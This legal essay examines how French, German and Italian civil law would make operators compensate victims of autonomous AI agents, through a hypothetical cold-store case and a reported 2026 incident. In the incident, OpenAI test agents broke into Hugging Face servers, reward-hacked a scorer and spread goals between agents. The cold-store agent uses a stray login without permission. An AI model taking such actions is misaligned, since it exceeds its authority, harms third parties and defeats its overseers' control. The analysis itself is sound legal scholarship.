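# Civil-law operator liability and the harms caused by autonomous AI agents

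## The question, the parties and a test case

Operator liability is the duty of a person or firm that runs an activity or system to compensate people harmed by it. Continental European countries have long imposed this duty on those who run railways, power plants and other dangerous installations, often regardless of whether they were careless. The question now is whether it should also apply to those who run AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on other computer systems with little human supervision. Businesses use them to write software, book transport and order stock. An agent sometimes harms a person or company that never dealt with the business running it, and the victim needs a legal basis for making someone else bear the loss.

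In continental Europe that reason has to come mostly from general civil codes, much of whose wording predates the computer. The European Union revised its law on defective products in 2024 to cover software, but has never enacted a separate regime for AI operators. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software* (Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, 2023), a volume whose first study the European Commission initiated, describes how existing law divides responsibility for damage caused by AI as a "largely unresolved question".

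### How a civil code moves a loss

A civil-law system is a legal order built on a general code, such as those of France, Germany, Italy or the Czech Republic. Lawyers call anything in this tradition "civilian". Herbots, in *The Principles of European Civil Liability Law and the Common Law*, contrasts it with the common law, which developed in England. Civil lawyers start from a general principle that causing damage may give rise to a claim, while common lawyers work with a collection of specific torts, each with its own definition and elements. This contrast is a little too neat, because although the French code comes close to such a general principle, the German code lists protected interests such as life, health and property, and a victim who has lost only money often falls outside the list.

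Everywhere, the person who suffers a loss bears it by default. If a pallet of fish spoils, the owner bears the loss unless they can show a recognised harm, a causal link and a ground for shifting the loss to someone else.

Harm means an injury, damaged property or, in some countries and circumstances, a purely financial loss. Causation means roughly that the harm would not have happened without the event, and that the connection between them is not too remote. Harm and causation alone rarely settle who pays, because any accident has many causes. The fish would not have spoiled if a firm had not bought a piece of software, if the programmer had taken another job, or if the owner had rented a different freezer. The ground is the reason why a particular one of these contributors should pay.

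Under the opening article of the Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model text drafted by a group of scholars, a person "to whom damage to another is legally attributed" must compensate for that damage (reproduced in Oertel 2024). Attribution may rest on that person's fault, on an abnormally dangerous activity, or on the act of an auxiliary (a helper). Product liability, which comes from EU legislation, gives somebody harmed by an AI agent a fourth possible ground for a claim.

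Under fault liability, the defendant pays because it took less care than the situation required. Liability for helpers and things makes an employer answer for its employees and, in several codes, makes whoever has custody of an animal or object answer for the harm it does. Strict liability for dangerous operations makes whoever runs something hazardous answer for the harm typical of that hazard, even if they were careful. Product liability falls on the manufacturer of a product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products and covers defects that arise from a system's learning after deployment.

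Werro and Büyüksagis, in *The bounds between negligence and strict liability*, trace liability of this sort to two justifications, unreasonable conduct and the risk that attaches to an activity or a thing however careful the defendant was. They find that legislators and courts tend to mix the two, for example in laws that demand heightened care from those who carry out hazardous operations. The four grounds are therefore less distinct than their labels suggest, and a fault claim against a firm with a risky tool can be quite similar to a strict liability claim.

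None of the grounds makes the agent itself liable. An agent has no assets, and tort law treats it as an object. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) uses the phrase "responsibility gap" for the strain that results when a highly autonomous object causes harm and cannot be liable for it. The paper also points out that owners, manufacturers or users can be liable instead, as they can for any other object, so the legal gap is narrower than the phrase suggests. It is still difficult to say which of them is liable, and on what ground.

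The operator, one candidate for liability, is the person or firm that runs an activity or system, controls its risk to some degree and benefits from it. Much of the European debate is about how much liability the operator should bear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, structured around a "single responsible operator".

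### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

Software has long been able to act on its own. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives automatic stock ordering as an example and notes that older agents typically performed specific tasks within pre-set limits. Such a program might order forty crates whenever stock drops below a hundred. If it orders forty crates too many, somebody can find the line of code responsible, and usually the person who wrote it.

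An AI agent, by contrast, is built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold, gives the model access to tools such as a browser, a database or an ordering system. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next action. This loop can run for minutes or days. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, contrasts earlier systems, which waited for a prompt, with agents, which plan, decide and act across many steps with minimal human supervision.

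There is no agreed test for when a program becomes an agent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, each a matter of degree: more complex goals, more complex environments, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action in the virtual or real world. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* separates single agents from "agentic AI", by which it generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task. The distinction matters less for liability than for engineering, so "agent" can cover both.

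An AI agent's choice of means matters most for a lawyer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states that computer programs "need not be constrained to actions explicitly defined by a human ...". Agents can also make plans for settings that nobody specified in advance. A business that uses an agent specifies the result it wants, but the act that hurts somebody may first arise while the agent is running, without anyone at the business having thought of it.

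Several parties are usually involved in such an act. The model developer trains the language model. The agent builder writes the scaffold, selects the tools and sets any limits on the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work. That term comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The user is the individual who types in the instruction, often an employee of the deployer. One firm can fill several of these roles, and "developer" can mean the builder of the model or of the agent, so it's worth saying which.

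The deployer and the operator will mostly be the same firm. The deployer is whoever uses the system, while the operator is whoever has some control over the risk and gets the benefit. A builder that hosts the agent on its own servers and changes it every week might fit the definition of operator as well as its customer does.

### The cold-store case

Take a food wholesaler that wants its lorries to spend less time waiting. It buys a logistics agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. The wholesaler connects the agent to its order book and transport schedule, and a dispatcher tells it to cut delays. One of the bottlenecks is a cold store that a separate company runs and many firms use. The agent comes across a login for the cold store's booking system and uses it without permission to move the wholesaler's lorries to the front of the queue.

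Delays fall, as the dispatcher asked, but at the cold store the new order takes effect before the staff know about it. A lorry backs into a bay that the printed schedule shows as empty and injures a worker. Deliveries that should have gone straight into the freezer stand on the dock all afternoon. Some of the food belongs to a private person who had rented space ahead of a family wedding, and a much larger amount belongs to a fish importer. A catering company that owns nothing in the building was relying on supplies from there. The supplies leave late, and the company's customers cancel.

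| Victim | What happened | Loss | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-store worker | Injury at the loading bay | €60,000 | Bodily injury |
| Private person | Spoiled food for private use | €5,000 | Private property |
| Fish importer | Spoiled stock | €200,000 | Business property |
| Catering company | Lost orders, nothing physically damaged | €400,000 | Pure economic loss |
| Total | | €665,000 | |

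The amounts are invented. The case includes four kinds of loss because legal systems treat them differently, sometimes very differently. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the victim's own body or property, makes up 60% of the total. A rule could therefore compensate the worker and both owners of spoiled food in full and still leave most of the total loss uncompensated.

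None of the four victims has a contract with the wholesaler, the agent builder or the model developer. The worker has an employer and the owners of the food have a storage contract, so the cold store may separately owe them compensation. In many countries, accident insurance would pay the worker first. The test case excludes these claims. It also leaves open whether the wholesaler should have watched the agent more closely and whether the builder could have blocked the login, because how much those two facts matter depends on the ground of liability.

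### How misalignment differs from malfunction, misuse and attack

Engineers would call what happened at the cold store misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and operator did not want. The same €665,000 loss could have had other causes. If the agent had been allowed to use the booking system but had scrambled the queue because it misread a date format, the cause would have been a malfunction, a failure to do the task. If the dispatcher had told it to break into the booking system and jump the queue, that would have been misuse, with a human wrongdoer. It would have been an attack if an outsider had taken control of the agent by hiding an instruction in a delivery note it was going to read.

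In the case as described, the agent did its task rather well. No person chose the harmful act, and no outsider caused it. These facts make misalignment awkward for liability rules. A malfunction suggests a defect, and misuse or an attack at least involves someone who meant to do wrong, even if that person has vanished or has no money. With misalignment, the victim can only look to firms that did not intend the harm.

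The boundaries between these four categories are not sharp. An instruction to cut delays "whatever it takes" moves the case some way towards misuse. An agent that obeys a hidden note from any stranger has a weakness that its builder might have fixed. No civil code contains the word "misalignment", so a court would have to analyse the case in terms of fault, custody, danger or defect. The victim may also be unable to tell which category applies, because someone at the cold store could not distinguish a misaligned agent using somebody's login from a human intruder.

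### The Hugging Face incident

A real case of this kind occurred in July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was running internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in those tests got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the intrusion mostly to a research model it had never intended to release, and partly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released to the public.

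The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous agent system from end to end, and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Clément Delangue, a co-founder, later wrote that they had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the intruders, and said so publicly on 21 July.

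Later accounts described wider access by the agents than the first. In its first disclosure, while still assessing the damage, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's August technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also reached production credentials and some internal data, and had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

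Besides Hugging Face, the agents entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used publicly exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. This is about as close as real events have come to the login in the cold-store case. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own updates, reports that by late September a wider review of the company's training and testing had found more incidents. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and found 53 instances in which agents put images provided by users on image-hosting sites. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that some of their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

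OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. In July the company described a security incident and models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its August account, says that OpenAI first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and later as one "driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It names four patterns. One is reward hacking, in which a model trained by trial and error to earn a reward finds a way to get it that its trainers never intended. Another is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. The other two patterns are unauthorised communication between agents and the spread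 of goals from one agent to another, though some agents that came across the others' plans declined to join in.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had communicated in this way, of which 700 took part in the attack. The groups also found that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, contrary to the common story that they broke in to steal the test answers. The agents could already produce answers, and they spent most of their effort making the scorer accept those answers as honestly earned. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had arrived at an answer, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

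OpenAI describes this as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the outside review gives that description considerable support. But OpenAI is also the company with the most to lose, and Forlini points out that it has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would help show how far the incident was from misuse. Human choices also mattered. OpenAI ran the models without its usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. In its own later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. Staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the intrusion, and in September a public interest law group sued, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

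The incident is legally simpler than the cold-store case in one way. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and gave them their task, so a victim would not have to work out which of three firms to sue. Other facts complicate the analysis. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two were not complete strangers, although OpenAI may well have had no relationship with the owners of the accounts on other services. The model that did most of the damage was never on the market, which is a problem for any claim that depends on a product. Nobody was hurt and no goods spoiled. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and much of that cost looks more like the caterer's loss than the fish importer's.

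## Liability for the operator's own fault

The four cold-store victims' simplest claim is that the wholesaler was careless. This claim needs no new law, because existing law already covers carelessness with tools. A court would look at how the wholesaler's managers chose the agent, set it up and supervised it. The agent's actions would matter mainly as evidence of what the managers did or failed to do.

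### What a victim has to prove

French law has the shortest test, requiring the victim to prove a fault, damage and a causal link between the two. Article 1240 of the Civil Code obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to remedy it, and article 1241 extends this to negligence and imprudence. The judge compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and will normally treat a breach of a statutory duty as a fault. The injured worker and the caterer with cancelled orders can rely on the same article, and neither has to show that the code protects their kind of interest.

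In Germany, a victim suing under section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB) must first show an injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" of similar standing. The victim must then connect that injury to the defendant's conduct. Where the defendant only created the conditions for an accident, courts ask whether it breached a safety duty (*Verkehrspflicht*), which requires whoever creates or controls a source of danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others. The injury must also be unlawful, which usually follows once the victim has proved these other elements, and the defendant must have acted intentionally or negligently. Courts judge negligence by an objective standard, so an operator can't excuse itself by saying that its managers did not understand software.

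The BGB has two further grounds for a claim by people whose interest is not on the list. Under section 823(2), a defendant is liable for culpably breaching a statute meant to protect people like the victim. Section 826 covers intentional harm inflicted in a way that offends good morals.

Italian law is somewhere in between. Article 2043 of the Civil Code requires an intentional or negligent act that causes "unjust" damage, meaning damage to an interest that the legal order protects. The code doesn't list those interests, so the courts have had to decide which ones qualify.

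In all three countries the victim must prove fault, which is hard when an AI agent caused the harm. The worker at the loading bay does not know what permissions the wholesaler gave the agent or whether anybody tested it, because that information is in the logs and settings of the wholesaler and the agent builder. German courts sometimes infer carelessness from a typical course of events, but there is hardly one for a program that comes across a login and uses it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove.

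### What care means for someone running an agent

No civil code defines careful use of an AI agent. A court would consider how likely harm was, how serious it could have been and how difficult a precaution would have been, as it does in cases involving scaffolding or delivery vans.

A food wholesaler that buys an agent because it is cheap, without reading the builder's warnings about what the agent does when something blocks its task, has chosen carelessly. But the wholesaler cannot inspect a language model, and a judge would hardly expect it to.

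Limiting the agent's permissions probably matters more. It takes little effort and works even if nobody can predict what the agent will try. An agent that works with the order book and the transport schedule does not need an unrestricted web browser or a shared mailbox full of old passwords. The wholesaler could have confined its agent to named systems, or required a person to approve the first use of any login.

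The wholesaler could also have tested the agent for a few weeks on copies of past orders to see whether it tends to go around obstacles. Finding no such tendency would be only limited evidence, because the trial may not have included a queue that the agent could not shorten by permitted means.

The duty to supervise is harder to define. Nobody can read every step of a system that takes thousands a day, and a firm that paid someone to try would save nothing by using the agent. A court could still expect alerts, spot checks and logs that somebody reads. Yacoubian's study of Swiss contract law, *Die Haftung des Vertragsschuldners beim Einsatz digitaler Systeme*, distinguishes misbehaviour that a user can recognise from misbehaviour that a user ought to recognise. A dispatcher who sees every lorry go straight to the front of a queue known to be slow has at least a reason to ask why.

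The duty to stop the agent after a warning is the easiest to apply. In the case behind Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), AI-written summaries in Google's search results had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. The publisher complained on 2 February 2026. Google referred it to an online form, and on 24 February asked for more information. In the meantime, a new search had produced a similar text. The court held it against Google that it had not compared the summary with its sources even after the complaints. In a fault claim over the Hugging Face intrusion, the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks earlier would matter for the same reason.

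All these duties fall on people, which is one answer to the worry that autonomous software leaves nobody to blame. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that AI does not inflict harm by itself, but through human decisions about how to build and use it. If lawmakers and judges accept that AI is "unpredictable", they may overlook precautions that somebody could have taken. This argument is useful, but it helps a victim only where the operator failed to take a reasonable precaution.

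### The AI Act as a standard of care

Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to an official list of an operator's duties. Deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. A claimant would want to cite these duties to show that a deployer was careless.

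A German claimant could use article 26 of the AI Act in two ways. Under section 823(1), the claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful operator does. Under section 823(2), the claimant could argue that article 26 is a protective statute, so that a culpable breach leads directly to liability. To accept this, a court must find that the article exists to protect individuals, that the claimant is one of them, and that the harm is of the kind the article is meant to prevent. The Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims fit the injured worker's claim quite well, the fish importer's less well, and the caterer's hardly at all.

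German courts have already disagreed about a comparable rule, article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court treated article 22 as a protective statute, ordered a credit-scoring firm to stop passing on fully automated scores about the claimant, and awarded €1,000 in damages (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A month earlier, in another scoring case, the Munich Higher Regional Court took the view that at least one of the claims could not be derived from article 22(1) (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Article 26 could easily divide the courts in the same way.

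A more basic obstacle to the argument is that the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU gave final approval to a postponement. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. Until then a deployer cannot breach article 26, so there can be no claim under section 823(2) for breaching it and no automatic fault in France. A judge may still read the article as a fair description of careful practice, since most of it is common sense, but the defendant will reply that legislators deliberately gave firms more time.

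Even after those dates, the wholesaler could argue that article 26 does not apply to it. The article's duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category based on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that schedules food lorries probably falls outside it. The classification does not depend on how much damage an agent could do with somebody else's login, which is a problem if misalignment is the main worry. The general duty of care applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk.

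### The caterer's €400,000

The caterer is the victim for whom the choice of country matters most. In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production it lost after someone damaged a power cable. In 1964 it allowed a claim for eggs ruined in an incubator during a power cut, because the eggs were property, while the factory had lost only money. The caterer is in the same position as the factory, and the fish importer is in the same position as the egg farmer.

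The caterer has other possible claims under German law, but they are narrow. Courts recognise a right to an established business as "another right" under section 823(1), but only against interference aimed at the business itself. The agent interfered with the cold store's bookings, on which the caterer merely happened to depend. German criminal law also punishes unauthorised access to protected data, which might support a claim under section 823(2) against a human intruder, at least for the people whom that law protects. But the offence requires intent, and nobody at the wholesaler intended any access, so on paper the victims of a misaligned agent have a weaker claim here than the victims of a hacker.

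Section 826 does cover pure economic loss. Its intent requirement is met if the defendant recognised that harm was likely and accepted it, even without wanting it. Suppose the cold store rings to say that the wholesaler's agent is disrupting everybody's deliveries, and a manager leaves the agent running because the lorries are finally on time. The caterer would have an arguable case. An operator who never found out what the agent was doing is not liable under section 826, however careless the operator was.

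France has no rule that excludes financial loss. In 1970 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, upheld compensation for a factory that had to stop production after a bulldozer cut a gas main. The facts were similar to those of the German cable case, but the result was the opposite. The loss must be certain and result directly from the fault. A French judge might award compensation for orders that customers cancelled that week, but not for customers who might have come back next year. If the caterer lost only a real chance of an order, the judge can award part of the order's value.

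Italian courts have moved towards the French position but have not fully adopted it. In 1971, in a case about the death of the Torino footballer Luigi Meroni, the Court of Cassation accepted that a third party can be liable for destroying the value of somebody else's contract. It required the loss to be final and irreplaceable, which is harder to show for a catering order than for a footballer. Later decisions widened the idea of unjust damage, but the caterer could not be sure of winning.

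The German restriction is meant to prevent a small act of carelessness from producing a ruinous bill, as it could when a blocked road or a dead cable costs thousands of businesses money. But an agent that works through other firms' computer systems will often cause this type of loss. In the cold-store case, the restriction removes the largest item from the claim even if the wholesaler was careless.

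### The same accident with and without carelessness

Suppose first that the wholesaler was careless. It gave the agent an open browser and access to a shared mailbox containing an old cold-store password, and nobody tested the agent before it was put to use. At eleven in the morning, the cold store telephoned to ask why the wholesaler's lorries kept jumping the queue. The dispatcher promised to look into it but went to lunch instead. If the victims can prove these facts and that they led to the harm, the likely results are as follows.

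| Victim | Loss | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-store worker | €60,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private person | €5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fish importer | €200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catering company | €400,000 | In principle | Generally no | Uncertain |
| Recoverable | | Up to €665,000 | €265,000 | €265,000 to €665,000 |

Suppose the wholesaler took all reasonable care. It bought an agent with a good record, tested it on two months of past orders and gave it access only to the systems it needed. It forbade the agent to enter other firms' systems and set an alert for unusual bookings. The agent still found the login in a delivery document it had to read for its work, and reached the booking system through a connection it was allowed to use for something else. The alert went off and the dispatcher stopped the agent within minutes, but the lorry was already backing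 into the bay.

On these facts, a claim based on the wholesaler's own fault fails in all three countries, and the victims recover nothing on that ground. The worker's injury and the damage to the fish are no smaller, and the wholesaler still had the benefit of faster deliveries up to that morning. The victims might do better against the agent builder or on another legal ground, but a claim based on fault cannot succeed if everyone took care.

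The two versions would be harder to tell apart in a real trial, because a judge who knows how the accident happened can nearly always think of one more precaution. The operator could have kept the password out of the delivery document, for example, or blocked the connection from reaching the booking system. A court that expects more such precautions will find fewer operators to have been careful.

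### What courts have decided so far

The most relevant judgments on automated systems come from Germany, and most of them concern false statements. An early exception is a 1970 Federal Court of Justice decision on a collision at a junction where a technical fault had shown green to traffic from conflicting directions. The case is a fairly clear example of a machine failing without anyone having been careless. The court declined to create strict liability for the authority that ran the lights and left that step to the legislature.

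The Kiel Regional Court heard a more recent case in February 2024. A business-information portal automatically collected notices from public registers, and its software attached one to the wrong company. The portal then published a notice that this company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was automatic, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software to produce its content. *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* (2024) lists the ruling under "Incorrectly Programmed AI", although "AI" is a loose description of software that matched records.

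Several courts have since dealt with generative AI. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement its chatbot Grok made about a German association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. That month a Frankfurt court rejected a claim over one of Google's AI summaries, partly because the context corrected the error. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court did accept that false AI information could in principle unlawfully impede a business.

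A May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm is closer to the wholesaler's position, because it concerned a firm's responsibility for a chatbot on its own service. Aesthetify, which provides cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that described its two doctors as specialists, although they had no specialist qualifications (Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*). The company corrected the chatbot but refused to give a formal undertaking not to repeat the statements. It denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote, but the court disagreed and found an impermissible commercial practice under unfair-competition law (CMS's *Germany* (2026) summarises the arguments).

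The Munich judgment against Google followed sixteen days later and contains the fullest reasoning. Search engines normally have to act only after notice of an obvious infringement, because they cannot check the whole internet. The court refused to extend this protection to AI summaries, because Google's system had written its own text and made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results. The court also pointed out that the publisher could not sue the websites instead, because they had never made the false statements.

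Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the courts in these rulings reach the same conclusion through different statutes. This is partly persuasive, although the Frankfurt claimant lost and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The line between arranging information and stating it is also less clear than the Munich court suggests. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* notes that search engines have long ranked and organised their results automatically.

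This position is not settled across Europe. In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated Google's automatic search suggestions as Google's own content, although it required Google to act only after notice. About five weeks later the French Cour de cassation rejected a claim for public insult over a similar suggestion. It reasoned that the process was automatic and its results a matter of chance, so Google had not intended to express anything. The French case turned on press law, not article 1240, but automation was a complete defence there, although it had not protected the portal in the Kiel case.

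A more important limitation for the cold-store victims is that most of the German decisions are orders to stop doing something, which German courts can make without finding fault. The Munich publisher did not have to prove that Google was negligent, but the injured worker must prove negligence to get €60,000. The rulings make it hard for a firm to treat an AI system's output as somebody else's act, but they don't settle how much care the firm owed.

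They also leave open which firm's act it is. A Munich copyright ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they controlled the process. Control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but simple prompts were not enough. "Cut delays" is a simple prompt, so a court that applied this reasoning to the cold store might attribute the act to the firms that built the agent and the model rather than to the wholesaler.

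### When running the machine is itself the fault

Courts have sometimes found operators at fault even though they had done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. In 1861 the Bavarian High Court of Appeal in Munich, deciding a claim against a railway under fault-based law, held that running a railway with locomotives was culpable in itself. No precaution could have excused the railway, so the liability was strict in effect, although the court still described it as fault. Ten years later, a German statute made railways strictly liable for deaths and injuries, and courts no longer needed to treat running a railway as fault in those cases.

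Yacoubian compares the railway judgment with a much later decision, from 1974, in which the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf found that leaving a washing machine unsupervised was a breach of care, although few people watch their laundry for an hour. Yacoubian describes the result of such overstretched duties as de facto strict liability, and regards it as incompatible with a system that keeps fault and strict liability separate.

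A court could reason the same way about AI agents and hold that a firm accepts the resulting harm when it releases a system that chooses its own means and that nobody can supervise step by step. The Munich judges came fairly close to this in 2026 when they based Google's responsibility on its decision to introduce the AI. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, an operator would also struggle to present the misuse of a stray login as a freak event.

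There are good reasons to expect more restraint from courts today. The railway court had no statute setting out how companies could run locomotives responsibly. The AI Act permits firms to use agents and sets conditions for the risky cases, so it would be odd for a judge to call the use itself careless. The legislature has also had plenty of opportunity to impose strict liability and has not done so. In 2022 the civil-law section of the German Jurists' Forum, a large association of lawyers, called for strict liability where autonomous systems pose considerable danger to people and property. *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by the German states' working group „Digitaler Neustart“, disagreed. It favoured keeping fault liability and easing the victim's burden of proof, on the ground that AI mainly makes accidents harder to explain, not more harmful. That assumption was easier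 to defend before agents began entering other companies' servers.

Courts seem more likely to accept that firms may use agents but impose increasingly strict requirements on their permissions, alerts and logs. This would give operators guidance on what to do, but victims would have to argue over technical precautions in every case without knowing in advance which ones the judge will require.

Under the 1861 approach, the careful wholesaler would be found at fault and owe €265,000 instead of nothing. This still would not help the German caterer, because the €400,000 would remain outside section 823(1). French courts have less reason to stretch the concept of fault, because the Civil Code's liability for things in custody does not require fault.

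## Treating the agent as a helper, an animal or a thing in custody

A careful wholesaler might still have to pay damages if the law made it liable for harm the agent causes, and not only for its managers' mistakes. Civil codes already contain such rules for employees, animals and, in some countries, objects. The legislators who wrote them had clerks, horses and collapsing buildings in mind, so a court would have to decide whether an AI agent is similar enough for one of the rules to apply.

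### Employers and their helpers

When a firm's driver knocks over a cyclist, the cyclist can usually claim compensation from the firm. This is vicarious liability, where one person is liable for a wrong that another commits while working for them. The law in European countries differs on whether the firm can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the driver carefully.

Section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB) applies to a principal who uses another person for a task, if that person unlawfully harms somebody while carrying it out. *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen* (Bezzenberger, 2005) sets out the section's requirements as a checklist. Once the victim has proved the helper's unlawful act, the court presumes that the principal was careless in selecting, equipping or supervising the helper, and that this carelessness led to the harm. The principal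 can rebut either presumption. Liability is still based on the principal's own fault, but the burden of proof is reversed.

German contract law is harsher. Saarland University's *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht* explains that section 278 BGB makes a party to a contract answer for the misconduct of anyone it uses to perform its obligations, and allows it no excuse. Because of this difference, German courts have been tempted to treat accidents as something like breaches of contract. In 1911 the Reichsgericht, then the highest civil court, allowed a contractual claim by a shopper injured by falling rolls of linoleum before she had bought anything. Courts also extend some contracts to protect outsiders, such as a customer's employees. If the wholesaler has its own contract with the cold store, the injured worker might try this argument, but it would hardly help the other three victims.

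Under article 1242(5) of the French Civil Code, principals are liable for damage that their helpers cause in the functions for which they are employed. In the translation in French Business Law's *Article 1242*, only parents and craftsmen can avoid liability under the article by proving that they could not have prevented the event. Since a 1988 ruling by the full court of the Cour de cassation, an employer avoids liability only if the employee acted outside their functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to the job. Under article 2049 of the Italian Civil Code, employers also cannot avoid liability by proving that they were careful, and Italian courts generally treat harm as sufficiently connected to the job if the job made it possible or easier.

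Suppose a human clerk at the wholesaler had used the cold store's login to jump the queue. The clerk had no permission, but was doing the job for the firm. A French or Italian employer would almost certainly be liable, while a German employer could still try to prove that it had chosen and supervised the clerk well.

### Whether software can be a helper

Section 831 refers to "another person", which an AI agent is not. A court could therefore apply it only by analogy, extending the rule to a similar case outside its wording. German and Austrian lawyers allow an analogy only if the law has an unplanned gap. Roubik (2020), in *Zivilrechtliche Haftungsfragen im Umgang mit künstlicher Intelligenz*, discusses how this requirement applies to contracts that software concludes under Austrian law. Some scholars find a gap because the legislature could not have had intelligent systems in mind. The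 counterargument is that there is no gap if existing rules already solve the problem, for example by treating the software as its user's tool. A German court could likewise find no gap in the cold-store victims' case, because section 823 already covers careless use of tools.

Treating AI agents like human assistants would help victims less in Germany than in France or Italy, where it would make even a careful operator pay. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, notes that German principals are liable for their assistants, human or artificial, only if they were at fault themselves. Applying section 831 to agents would therefore help victims with proof but would not make a careful operator liable.

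Some features of an agent fit the rules on helpers rather well. Rüfner's *§ 831 BGB und die Haftung für Hilfspersonen / Tatbestände der Gefährdungshaftung* (2012) states that the helper must be subject to the principal's instructions, as employees always are. An agent that works on a dispatcher's instructions is in a comparable position. The helper must also have acted in carrying out the task, not merely on the occasion of it. A model answer from the University of Würzburg treats theft by a firm's workers as merely on the occasion of the task, because stealing normally has no real connection with the job. The agent used the login to cut delays, as the dispatcher had asked, and not for its own gain, so its act is more closely connected with the job than the workers' theft. The connection would be weaker for an agent that had picked up a goal from other agents, as some did in the Hugging Face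 incident.

Deciding when an agent has done something wrong is harder. Under section 831, according to Rüfner's notes, the helper's act must be unlawful but need not be culpable, so a German court would not have to decide whether software can be negligent. French courts, however, generally look for a fault by the helper, and the Italian article requires an unlawful act. Even in Germany, a principal is not liable if the helper behaved as a careful person would have. Courts in all three countries therefore need some standard for the agent's conduct.

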